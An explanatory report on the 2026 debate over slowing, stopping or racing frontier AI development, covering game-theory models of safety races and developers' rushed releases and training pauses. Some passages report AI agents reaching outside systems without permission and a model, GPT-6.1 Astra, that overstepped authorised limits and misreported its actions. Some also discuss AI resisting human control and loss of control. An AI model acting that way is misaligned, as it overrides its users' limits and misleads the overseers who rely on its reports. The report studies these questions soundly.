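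Even a long delay achieves little if researchers don't know how to use it. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that the "security measures" and "oversight" named in the July letter could constrain a superintelligence that improves itself. He writes that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% or an at least 90% chance of destroying civilization. He argues that a bridge would be closed immediately if engineers disagreed about it in that way.

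Amodei calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well. Supporters of a pause could use this against him, because researchers can study existing models without anyone training stronger ones. He could reply with Anthropic's claim that some dangers may appear only in more capable systems. If so, a pause would stop helping once researchers had learned what they could from existing models, and nobody knows how long that would take.

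The main objection to stopping is that less careful developers would continue and take the lead, which is also Anthropic's argument against pausing alone. Lifland and colleagues' warning about theft partly answers this, because China could steal a dangerous model trained in the United States. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, and doubts that China would push the frontier much further by itself. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. If Amodei would, he disagrees with the pause's supporters mostly about diplomacy and verification. Otherwise, he must think the benefits of continuing outweigh the danger even without a rival.

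### Keeping full speed

The Trump administration set out its case for full speed in *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025). It described AI as a race that the United States must win, as it won the space race, because the country with the largest AI industry would set global standards and gain economic and military advantages. It wanted fewer regulations, faster construction of data centres, and support for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

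The administration doesn't oppose every precaution. In September 2026, Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei writes that it recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. But the accord is voluntary, so it doesn't legally limit how fast a company develops AI.

Huang has questioned the danger itself. On the No Priors podcast in January 2026, he said that nobody was close to building a godlike AI, and that constant predictions of doom discourage the investment that would make AI safer and more useful. On this view, developers make AI safer by improving it, so slowing development would also delay safety improvements. Huang made these remarks six months before the Hugging Face attack. He has a financial interest in fast development, since AI companies buy Nvidia's chips.

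In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), Mark Zuckerberg argued that keeping models closed wouldn't keep them from China, because America's adversaries are good at espionage, and would only deny them to start-ups, universities and small businesses. Lifland and colleagues also expect theft, but conclude that developers shouldn't train the most dangerous models at all. Zuckerberg's case for releasing a model openly makes sense only if the model is safe enough for everyone to have.

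Delay would also postpone AI's benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and writes that his father died of a disease that researchers cured a few years later. People who don't support full speed also hope for such benefits. Platformer calls Zuckerberg a relative latecomer to AI boosterism, citing optimistic essays by Altman from 2021 and 2024 and by Amodei from 2024.

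The strongest objection is that winning the race is no help if the winner can't control what it has built. Carroll fears that everyone will lose in an international race to the bottom. A supporter of full speed can reply that no one has proved there is runaway acceleration. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI reported in November that its progress had sped up only slightly, on a measure similar to the one METR used at Anthropic. Recent gains also depended on huge increases in money and computing power, which may not continue. These are good reasons to doubt the shortest timelines, but weaker reasons to reject the July letter's request, because governments could develop the means to slow down without using them.

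### Whether safety rules protect incumbents

In his Paris speech, Vance also said that when a massive incumbent asks for safety regulation, people should ask whether the regulation would benefit the public or the incumbent. Huang made a similar charge against Amodei in June 2025, claiming that Amodei considers AI so scary that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic denied that Amodei had ever said this.

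Critics repeated the charge after Amodei's second essay. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, said that rules aimed at companies with large legal teams would let those companies write the rules and shut others out, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He also objected that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who could stop it. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a partisan opinion piece, alleges that the outside auditors would come from a network with financial and personal ties to Anthropic.

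That allegation is partly right about METR, the evaluator Amodei names. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to those companies' employees. An agency that chose and paid the evaluators could reduce this problem, though the agency would have the power that worries Le Pogam.

Amodei's proposed law would apply only to frontier companies, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. This would spare most start-ups, but not a company trying to catch up with the leaders. If the rules cost each company $100 million a year, that would be 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but 20% for one that earns $500 million. A waiting period that applies only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own 14-day rule does, could have the opposite effect by slowing the leader while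 its rivals catch up.

Open-weight developers have a separate reason to worry, because they can't withdraw a model after release or control the safeguards on other people's copies. A rule requiring lasting safeguards would therefore be much harder for them to meet, even if nobody wrote it to exclude them. Willison notes that Anthropic was not on a list of companies that signed a letter supporting open-weight models. Anthropic responded that it had never advocated banning such models, but it called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a company trains its model on another model's answers. A crackdown might keep dangerous abilities from spreading, and it would also protect Anthropic's lead.

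A rule can benefit Anthropic and still make AI safer. The conflict of interest is a good reason to keep the company from choosing its own evaluators or setting its rivals' thresholds, but it isn't evidence of how dangerous the next models will be.

### Where the positions part

| Question | Slowing down | Stopping | Full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| How near is the danger? | Serious damage possible in 6–12 months | Loss of control possible within about a year | Distant or unproven |
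| Can safety work use extra time? | Yes, and a year or two could help greatly | Only if developers stop training stronger models meanwhile | AI becomes safer as it improves |
| What would rivals do? | Accept shared rules if governments enforce them | Join an agreement, or steal what others build | Take the lead |
| What would delay cost? | Some revenue and part of the American lead | Less than a catastrophe | Medical and economic progress, and possibly the American lead |

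People who agree on how near the danger is can still disagree about whether to pause AI development. Amodei and Christiano both think AI could do enormous harm within about a year, but only Christiano wants a pause. Amodei is more confident that safety research can succeed while AI keeps getting more capable. Better evidence about whether it can would do more to resolve their disagreement than another forecast of when AI will surpass human researchers.

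The harm from delay may also matter less than it first seems. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent one in ten of those deaths, a year's delay would lose 6 million lives. But if AI might otherwise kill all 8 billion people, the delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of that by more than 0.075 percentage points. For someone who thinks the chance is 10%, lowering it to 9.9% would be enough.

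A supporter of full speed could accept this calculation and still oppose the delay, because it could raise the chance of catastrophe by letting a less careful developer take the lead.

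## How competition changes the incentive to be careful

A developer that would be careful if it had no rivals may take more risks when one could get ahead. Economists and philosophers study this with game theory, which analyzes how people or groups choose when the outcome for each also depends on what the others do. Their models are far simpler than the AI industry, but they show which assumptions lead to a dangerous race and which to caution.

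### Two developers and one prize

Suppose two equally able developers compete for a prize worth 100, and the loser gets nothing. Each can be careful or skimp on safety. A careful winner never causes a disaster, but a winner that skimped has a 40% chance of causing one, in which case it gets nothing either. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one skimps, it works faster and has a 90% chance of winning.

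A developer that skimps on safety while its rival is careful therefore has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 0.6 × 100 = 54. Each cell below gives A's expected payoff, then B's.

| | B is careful | B skimps |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 50, 50 | 10, 54 |
| A skimps | 54, 10 | 30, 30 |

If developer B is careful, developer A gets 54 by skimping and 50 by being careful. If B skimps, A gets 30 by skimping and 10 by being careful. Skimping is better for A either way, and B is in the same position, so both skimp and each gets 30. Each would get 50 if both were careful, but neither can bring that about by changing only its own choice. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma, and they call a set of choices a Nash equilibrium when no player can do better by changing its own choice alone.

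Now raise the chance that a skimping winner causes a disaster from 40% to 50%, and change nothing else.

| | B is careful | B skimps |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 50, 50 | 10, 45 |
| A skimps | 45, 10 | 25, 25 |

Skimping against a careful rival now brings a developer only 45, less than it would get by also being careful, so mutual care is stable. Mutual skimping is also stable, because a developer that is careful while its rival skimps gets 10 instead of 25. The outcome depends on what each developer expects the other to do. With these numbers, a developer does better by being careful only if it thinks there is more than a 75% chance that its rival will be careful.

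### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards its rivals. When e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster, and when e is 0, teams don't care who wins. The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is small, a team can overtake a much more skilled rival by cutting back on safety.

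In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose two teams start with complete safety, and μ and e both equal 1. If one team cuts its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by one point. Winning is worth s, so the team gains 0.01 × s. But its risk also rises by one point in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.01 × ½ = 0.005.

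At complete safety the gain is 0.01, twice the cost, so both teams cut. At s = 0.8 the gain is 0.008, and they cut again. They stop at 0.5, where gain and cost are equal, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With n teams, the gain from a small cut is proportional to s × e / μ and the cost to 1 / n. Setting them equal gives:

s = μ / (e × n)

If the result is 1 or more, teams choose complete safety. Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because each team expects to win less often. Each team is therefore less likely to suffer from its own cuts to safety, which still improve its chances of winning as much as before.

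The next table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to three assumptions about what teams know.

| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The chance of disaster is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If all the teams' capabilities are public, the leader chooses the highest level of safety it can without prompting the second team to undercut it. If e is 1 and the leader is 0.3 ahead in capability, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, because its rival would have to drop all precautions to draw level. Two teams that know they are almost tied will therefore take almost no precautions.

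Adding teams can reduce the danger. When e is 0.5, μ is 4 and each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

### Trust and knowledge of rivals

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) discusses five factors that help developers cooperate. Four of them correspond to payoffs in the tables above. Developers cooperate more easily when they gain a lot if both are careful (shared upside), lose a lot if both skimp (shared downside), gain little by skimping when a rival is careful (low advantage), and lose little by being careful when a rival skimps (low exposure). The fifth factor is trust that the other side will cooperate.

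These factors can substitute for one another. In the second table, if a careful developer facing a skimping rival got 20 instead of 10, it would need to be only 50% confident that its rival would be careful, not 75%. In the first table, trust alone doesn't help, because a developer gets more by skimping even if its rival is certain to be careful. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield also recommend correcting false beliefs, such as the belief that developers' interests conflict more than they do.

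Better information about rivals can raise or lower risk. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, note that competitors who overestimate a rival may invest too much in capability, which raises the risk. Others may learn that they are far behind and give up, which lowers it.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Armstrong and colleagues about secrecy. In their game, two companies continuously choose how fast to develop. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed, and disaster becomes possible once the more capable company's AI is above it. The companies can pace themselves by staying level with the threshold. If either speeds past it, the other can start racing too, and the prospect of that response can deter both from doing so.

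Secrecy weakens this deterrent because a company that can hide its newest model for a long time can build a large lead before its rival reacts. At intermediate levels of risk, Fudenberg and Koh find a maximum delay beyond which pacing breaks down. Frontier developers keep some of their strongest models internal for months. In Armstrong's model, teams choose their safety level only once, so they cannot respond to each other. Frontier developers make many decisions over several years, which is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's game.

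### When a safety rule helps

*To regulate or not* (Han and colleagues, 2019) describes a race as a fixed number of development steps. Skipping safety makes a developer faster and saves money, but the more often a developer does it, the greater the risk of a setback. The effect of a safety rule depends on how long the race lasts.

In a short race, the final prize matters much more than revenue along the way. Suppose skipping safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, and getting the prize that much sooner makes it worth 1.5 times as much. If the prize is worth 1 to careful developers, two of them racing each expect 0.5. Two that skip safety each expect 0.75 multiplied by the chance of avoiding a setback.

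If the risk of a setback is below one third, two competing developers both do better when both skip safety, so a rule requiring safety would leave them worse off. Without a rule, a developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to be careful or careless will choose safety only if the risk is above 78%. Between one third and 78%, developers skip safety even though both would do better if both were careful, so a rule would help them.

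In a long race, revenue along the way matters more. Han and colleagues conclude that society would sometimes gain if developers in such a race took more risks, so a strict rule could do harm. But in their basic model, a setback affects only the developer that took the risk. If it also harmed the public, rules would be worthwhile at lower levels of risk.

### Racing for a prize with negative value

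Competition can keep companies in a race that each would prefer nobody had started. Suppose a disaster is worth −100 to a company whether or not it joins the race. The chance of disaster is 30% if the company stays out and 35% if it joins. If it joins and there is no disaster, it has a 50% chance of winning a prize worth 20. Staying out is worth −30 and joining is worth −35 + 0.65 × 0.5 × 20 = −28.5, so the company joins, although it would prefer the 0 it would get if nobody built the technology.

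Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that this happens once the market is large enough. In their model, each company divides its resources between speed and safety, and puts a larger share into speed when there are more companies. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would affect companies even if they had stayed out of the race, so they may as well try to win. This could explain why some company leaders both warn about AI and invest billions in it. It would also give them a selfish reason to support rules that bind everyone.

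*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls a similar situation a "suicide region". It assumes two identical players and takes the speed of safety research as given, so neither player can make the race safer by spending more on safety.

In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving companies more resources always brings advanced AI sooner. When there are few companies, it can also make AI safer, because they spend some of those resources on safety. Limiting computing power could therefore make AI less safe when there are few competitors.

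### How much competition could speed up development

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to quantify these incentives. In the model, three developers choose how much of their computing power to spend on capability research during a takeoff, the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the developers race, the takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, it lasts 69 months and the chance is 6%.

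Gan calculates how much danger a month's delay must remove before a developer accepts it. Danger is measured as cumulative hazard, where 1% is close to one percentage point of risk when the total is small. For the three developers acting together, the delay must remove 0.25%, which matches the monthly cost of receiving profits later. A developer acting alone counts only a third of the danger it adds, so the delay must remove 0.75%. The chance of losing the prize to a rival adds another 7.5%, bringing the amount the delay must remove to about 8.3%.

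That 7.5% comes from Gan's assumptions, not from evidence about real companies. Gan assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, then set the strength of competition to produce that result. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the total falls to 1.7%, and the common rule lowers the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69.

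If a safety improvement makes each step less dangerous, a company can take the next step sooner at the same risk. In Gan's scenario, making safety research 25% more productive would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if nobody changed pace. But developers respond by raising their research share from 50% to 61%, which brings the chance back up to 66%. Across several such improvements, this response cancels 26–34% of the safety gain.

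Gan also uses the model to assess the White House accord, which provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed. If the accord led every developer to raise its safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. Adding a common rule on speed to the 25% safety share would lower it to 4%.

Restraint by one developer has a smaller effect than a common rule. If one of the three slows to the rule's level, the others reduce their research share only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, providing about 27% of the improvement that the rule would bring. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also expect rivals to slow down when one company makes a credible commitment to caution. Both results contradict the claim that a developer achieves nothing by slowing down alone. However, in Gan's model, a small slowdown can make rivals speed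 up if the prize is small enough.

Rivals that are behind may be the hardest to restrain. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study when states use a technology before they know how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state won't use a risky technology unless it catches up. A capable and very hostile state may use it while still behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that human participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. They also responded to their opponent's earlier choices, so their attitude to risk alone didn't explain their behavior.

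### When capability arrives early

Unexpectedly fast progress adds to these pressures if safety work can't speed up to match. Suppose researchers need 24 months to develop a set of safety methods, and everyone expects dangerous capabilities to arrive in 24 months. The table shows how much of the work is complete if the capabilities arrive sooner. In the last column, AI helps the researchers work 1.3 times as fast.

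| Dangerous capabilities arrive after | Safety work done at normal speed | Safety work done at 1.3 times normal speed |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 100% | 100% |
| 18 months | 75% | 98% |
| 14 months (progress 1.7 times as fast) | 59% | 76% |
| 12 months (progress twice as fast) | 50% | 65% |

A developer with no rivals could respond to the 14-month case by waiting another ten months. A developer with a three-month lead that it won't give up can wait only three, which raises the completed share from 59% to 71%. Competition therefore makes a release less safe after a forecasting error that would otherwise only have delayed it.

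The remaining risk need not be proportional to the share of safety work left unfinished. The last part may matter little, or none of the methods may work until all of them are ready. Gan assumes that each month of safety research lowers later risk by about 8%. On that assumption, losing ten months of research would leave the risk more than twice as high as it would otherwise be.

An early arrival can also end restraint that had been stable. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, suppose the risk is the same however far AI is above the safety threshold. The companies' top speed is v, and safety advances at speed g. A company's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β.

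If both companies race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (v − g)(α − β). When the risk of disaster per unit of time is below that amount, racing is worth more to both, so permanent pacing is not stable. A company whose rival always races loses (v − g)α in profit growth if it slows down. When the risk is above that higher amount, the company prefers to slow down, so permanent racing is not stable. Between the two amounts, both racing and pacing can be stable.

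With α = 2, β = 1, v = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. At a risk of 1.2, pacing is stable and permanent racing is not. If a discovery doubles the companies' top speed but safety advances at the same rate as before, the limits rise to 1.5 and 3. Permanent racing is then stable and pacing is not, even though AI above the threshold is no more dangerous than before. If the risk rose with the distance above the threshold, faster racing would become dangerous sooner, which would partly offset this effect.

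### When safety helps a developer compete

Competition can also reward care. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of drug companies, which race to reach the market but rarely compete by lowering safety standards. Regulators reject drugs that haven't been tested properly, injured patients can sue, and doctors and patients prefer medicines with a good safety record. AI developers don't yet face comparable pressure, because most customers struggle to judge a model's safety and may choose on features and performance.

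*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models reputation as a chance that a careless developer is found out and loses all its customers. In the first payoff table, a developer that skimped against a careful rival expected 54. A 10% chance of exposure lowers that to 48.6, less than the 50 it would expect if both were careful. Mutual care therefore becomes stable, although mutual skimping remains stable too. If an exposed winner's customers go to the other developer, unless that one is also exposed, the chance must reach about 32% before care is the better choice whether the rival is careful or not.

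Liability could have a similar effect. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) calculate what share of the harm from an unsafe AI system a company with no competitors should pay for. Suppose a safe system earns the company 10 and benefits its customers by a further 30, while an unsafe one does 400 of harm. The company receives a quarter of the total benefit, so it makes the socially best decision if it pays for a quarter of the harm, or 100. If it had to pay for all of the harm, it would be too cautious, because its customers receive most of the benefit.

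When a company has a competitor, even the right level of liability may not lead it to release at the right time. If the first company to release gains a lasting advantage, both may release too early, especially when their systems are likely to have the same faults. But Choi and colleagues also find that competition can make companies too slow. When a company's own tests are not very informative, it may wait for its competitor to release first and discover the problems. Their model assumes that a company can withdraw an unsafe system and prevent further harm, which would not be true of an escaped or open-weight model.

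The optimistic theory is therefore most plausible for frequent, visible harms that fall on customers, such as data leaks or agents that delete files. A company can survive such an incident, so it can still pay compensation and lose business to a safer rival. The theory is least plausible for a rare catastrophe that mostly harms other people. A company worth $500 billion can't pay $2.5 trillion, a quarter of the damage from a $10 trillion catastrophe, and losing future customers is no punishment if the catastrophe destroys the market.

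A developer may earn a good reputation by preventing everyday failures while neglecting rare dangers. Customers' demand for safety reduces those dangers only to the extent that the same work prevents both. Better security against hackers probably helps with both, but making a chatbot more accurate may not make it less likely to resist human control.

### What has been measured

Most of the numbers in these models are assumptions or judgements.

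| Quantity | Source |
|---|---|
| Number of competitors | Observable, but depends on which companies count as serious rivals |
| Tendency to take risks when behind | Experiment with people playing a game, not with companies |
| Value of winning, enmity, and speed gained by skimping | Chosen to illustrate the models |
| Gan's 18-month takeoff and 75% chance of catastrophe | Judgements by the AI Futures Project |
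| Gan's research share of 50% and safety share of 5% | Assumed |
| Gan's rate of safety learning | Fitted to a judgement that strict regulation would lower the risk to 40% |
| Gan's strength of competition | Fitted to the assumed 50% research share |

The chance of catastrophe matters most, and estimates of it differ widely. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates are 5–10%. In Gan's model, if the chance is below about 12%, developers would not choose the assumed research share at any level of competition. But the surveys didn't ask about a full-speed takeoff, which should be riskier than AI development in general. The model also stops working when the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, because slowing down would then mean more time with systems that are already dangerous.

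The direction of the effect is better supported than its size. Armstrong and colleagues, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, and Gan use different models, and all find that adding competitors usually raises the total risk. All three assume that the first to succeed gets something that latecomers don't. That advantage shrinks if customers can easily switch to a later and safer model.

Nobody has published a good measurement of how much time developers save by being careless. Gan's assumptions suggest that the time saved depends on the kind of safety work they cut. A developer that moved its entire 5% safety share into capability research would finish the 18-month takeoff only about two weeks sooner, which would improve its odds against an equal rival by about 4%. Skipping three months of testing that delayed development would improve its odds by about 25%.

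## What developers did when competition and caution conflicted

Developers have rushed to release models when rivals were close, and in 2026 they also gave up time and revenue for safety. Their reasons for releasing a model are much harder to check than the release date, because companies choose which reasons to publish, and employees who talk to reporters anonymously may be more worried than colleagues who don't.

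### Rushed releases, 2022 to 2025

Google developed much of the technology behind modern chatbots, but OpenAI's ChatGPT caught it "flat-footed" in November 2022 (Siegler, 2026, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*). The New York Times reported that Google's management declared a "code red" within weeks. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and opened it to the public in March. Bloomberg, citing interviews with current and former employees, reported that some staff who tested Bard had asked Google not to launch it, and that a manager had overruled reviewers who thought it wasn't ready. Google described Bard as an experiment and said responsible AI remained a priority.

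OpenAI's staff described similar pressure over GPT-4o, which it launched on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had fit the model's safety tests into about a week and had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether it was safe to release. OpenAI said the launch had been stressful for its teams but denied cutting corners.

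In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI now gave staff and outside testers days to examine its models, instead of the months they had once had. People familiar with the tests blamed competition. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Both explanations could be true, since a computer can run thousands of tests overnight. But a one-week test could easily miss dangerous abilities that take longer to find. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

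Some developers also published safety documents late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but didn't publish its model card, which describes a model and its test results, until about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its model card in August. Customers were therefore using both models before outsiders could read the test results, though late publication doesn't prove that the tests were late or poor.

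In December 2025 OpenAI declared its own "code red". Axios (2025) reported that Sam Altman told employees to focus on improving ChatGPT, and that he was under pressure from Wall Street, users and Google. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI delayed work on advertising and on shopping and health agents so it could do this. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 later that month. The episode shows that a rival could change OpenAI's priorities within days, though the delayed projects were commercial and had little to do with safety.

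### The money at stake

Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, report that Anthropic told investors in its IPO prospectus that new models drive its customers' usage and therefore its revenue. Anthropic also called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development." Investors can sue a company that misleads them in a prospectus, so these statements are better evidence of Anthropic's incentives than a remark in an interview.

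Anthropic had a lot of revenue at stake in 2026. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, up 45% from the second quarter. These figures imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, so quarterly growth slowed from about 150% to 45%. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to models that users liked less than OpenAI's, though seasonal demand and customers' concerns about data retention may also have contributed.

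If a six-week delay put Anthropic six weeks behind on a path of 45% growth per quarter, its revenue would be about 16% lower than planned for as long as it stayed behind. In a quarter like the third, that would be roughly $2.7 billion. This is close to a worst case because it assumes all growth depends on the delayed model.

Anthropic's costs, by contrast, continue during a delay. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that customers mostly pay for what they use, while many of Anthropic's infrastructure costs are fixed, so slow growth could leave it short of cash. The company has agreed to buy $475 billion of computing capacity over the next decade, mostly under contracts it can't cancel, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. Mowshowitz puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion. One contract, with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, will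 cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. At that rate, six weeks costs about $4.3 billion. Anthropic has to pay this even if it delays training, though it can use the chips to serve customers in the meantime.

Anthropic can afford to wait, though. By Mowshowitz's count, it has $131 billion on hand, enough to pay the full SpaceXAI bill for three and a half years. A six-week delay is a much greater threat to its position against OpenAI and Google than to its survival.

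Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November, and its share price became a daily public measure of how investors saw its prospects. Mowshowitz expects the founders to keep control through a special class of shares, so outside shareholders can't easily vote for faster releases. But they can sell their shares, which makes it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money or pay staff in shares. Scripps News reported that the company's valuation reached $2 trillion on the first day of trading and later settled at around $1.3 trillion.

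Investors didn't clearly punish Anthropic for caution. Its shares, which sold for $83 each in the listing, first fell below that price in early trading on 24 November, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. On 30 November, when Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model, they rose 15.9% to $106.45, ABC News reported. But since October investors could read in the prospectus about a delay, and other news may have moved the price.

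Safety work also competes for computing power. Wang and Soni report that safety received about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July, close to the 5% Gan assumed in his model of a race. Anthropic told investors that the return on its safety spending was unclear. It also warned that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. David Hsu of the Wharton School says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that the company is asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety.

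### What developers held back in 2026

| Episode | Held back | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos, from April | General access | About two months, until Anthropic released a model of the same class | Use by about 40 companies |
| OpenAI's training pauses | Some training of its strongest models | Two weeks in August, then a wider pause from September | Release of GPT-6 Astra in September |
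| Anthropic's training pause, summer | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Release of Claude Opus 5.5 in September |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Its strongest cyber features | From launch, with no stated end | Broad release of the rest |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | The whole public release | OpenAI shelved it | Release of GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later |
| Anthropic's next model | Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training | At least six weeks, from November to January | Smaller-scale research and new releases |
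| New frontier Claude models | Use in research to make later models more capable | 14 days after training | Safety and security research |

Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release because the model could find and exploit flaws in widely used software. Anthropic instead gave access to around forty companies. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* says that an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach the model on the first day. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Amodei has said that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back the Mythos models, according to a Reuters report cited by Freedom Bunker.

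The government influenced some of Anthropic's decisions. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* describes a report that the White House asked the company not to give more customers access to Mythos. Officials were worried about its cyber abilities and about whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both the government and more customers. In June a government directive forced Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The White House then asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Altman told employees that a limited release was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). These restrictions are poor evidence of what either company would have done on its own.

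OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents reached outside systems without permission. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic then disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents of its own. A person familiar with the companies said in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that the July attack on Hugging Face had started a broader shift in thinking about how to build larger models safely.

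**GPT-6 Astra.** In August OpenAI slowed the model's release because it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" danger level in its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting that framework at the same time. In September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at the critical level for cybersecurity, and said it would release the model broadly but initially limit the most powerful cyber features to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). This let OpenAI compete for ordinary customers while holding back the features it considered most dangerous, though the protection depends on how well its filters keep other users from reaching those abilities.

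OpenAI gave up more when it halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September. It was concerned about whether the model stayed within the limits users had authorised and accurately reported what it had done. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University welcomed the decision, but said outsiders needed a way to find out how OpenAI had made it. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone debated the decision, since nobody would ask whether to sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

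OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. The delay made users safer only if the newer model behaves better in real use, and passing the tests that GPT-6.1 failed would not prove that it does. Barez warned that training a model to do better on those tests might leave the underlying problem in place.

**Anthropic's six-week delay.** Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if it wasn't satisfied by January. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead, and he called it "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

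Anthropic has kept doing smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects will make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). It also released Fable 5.2 to the public and Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations on 9 November, during the delay. "We called for pacing, not pausing," Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told CNBC.

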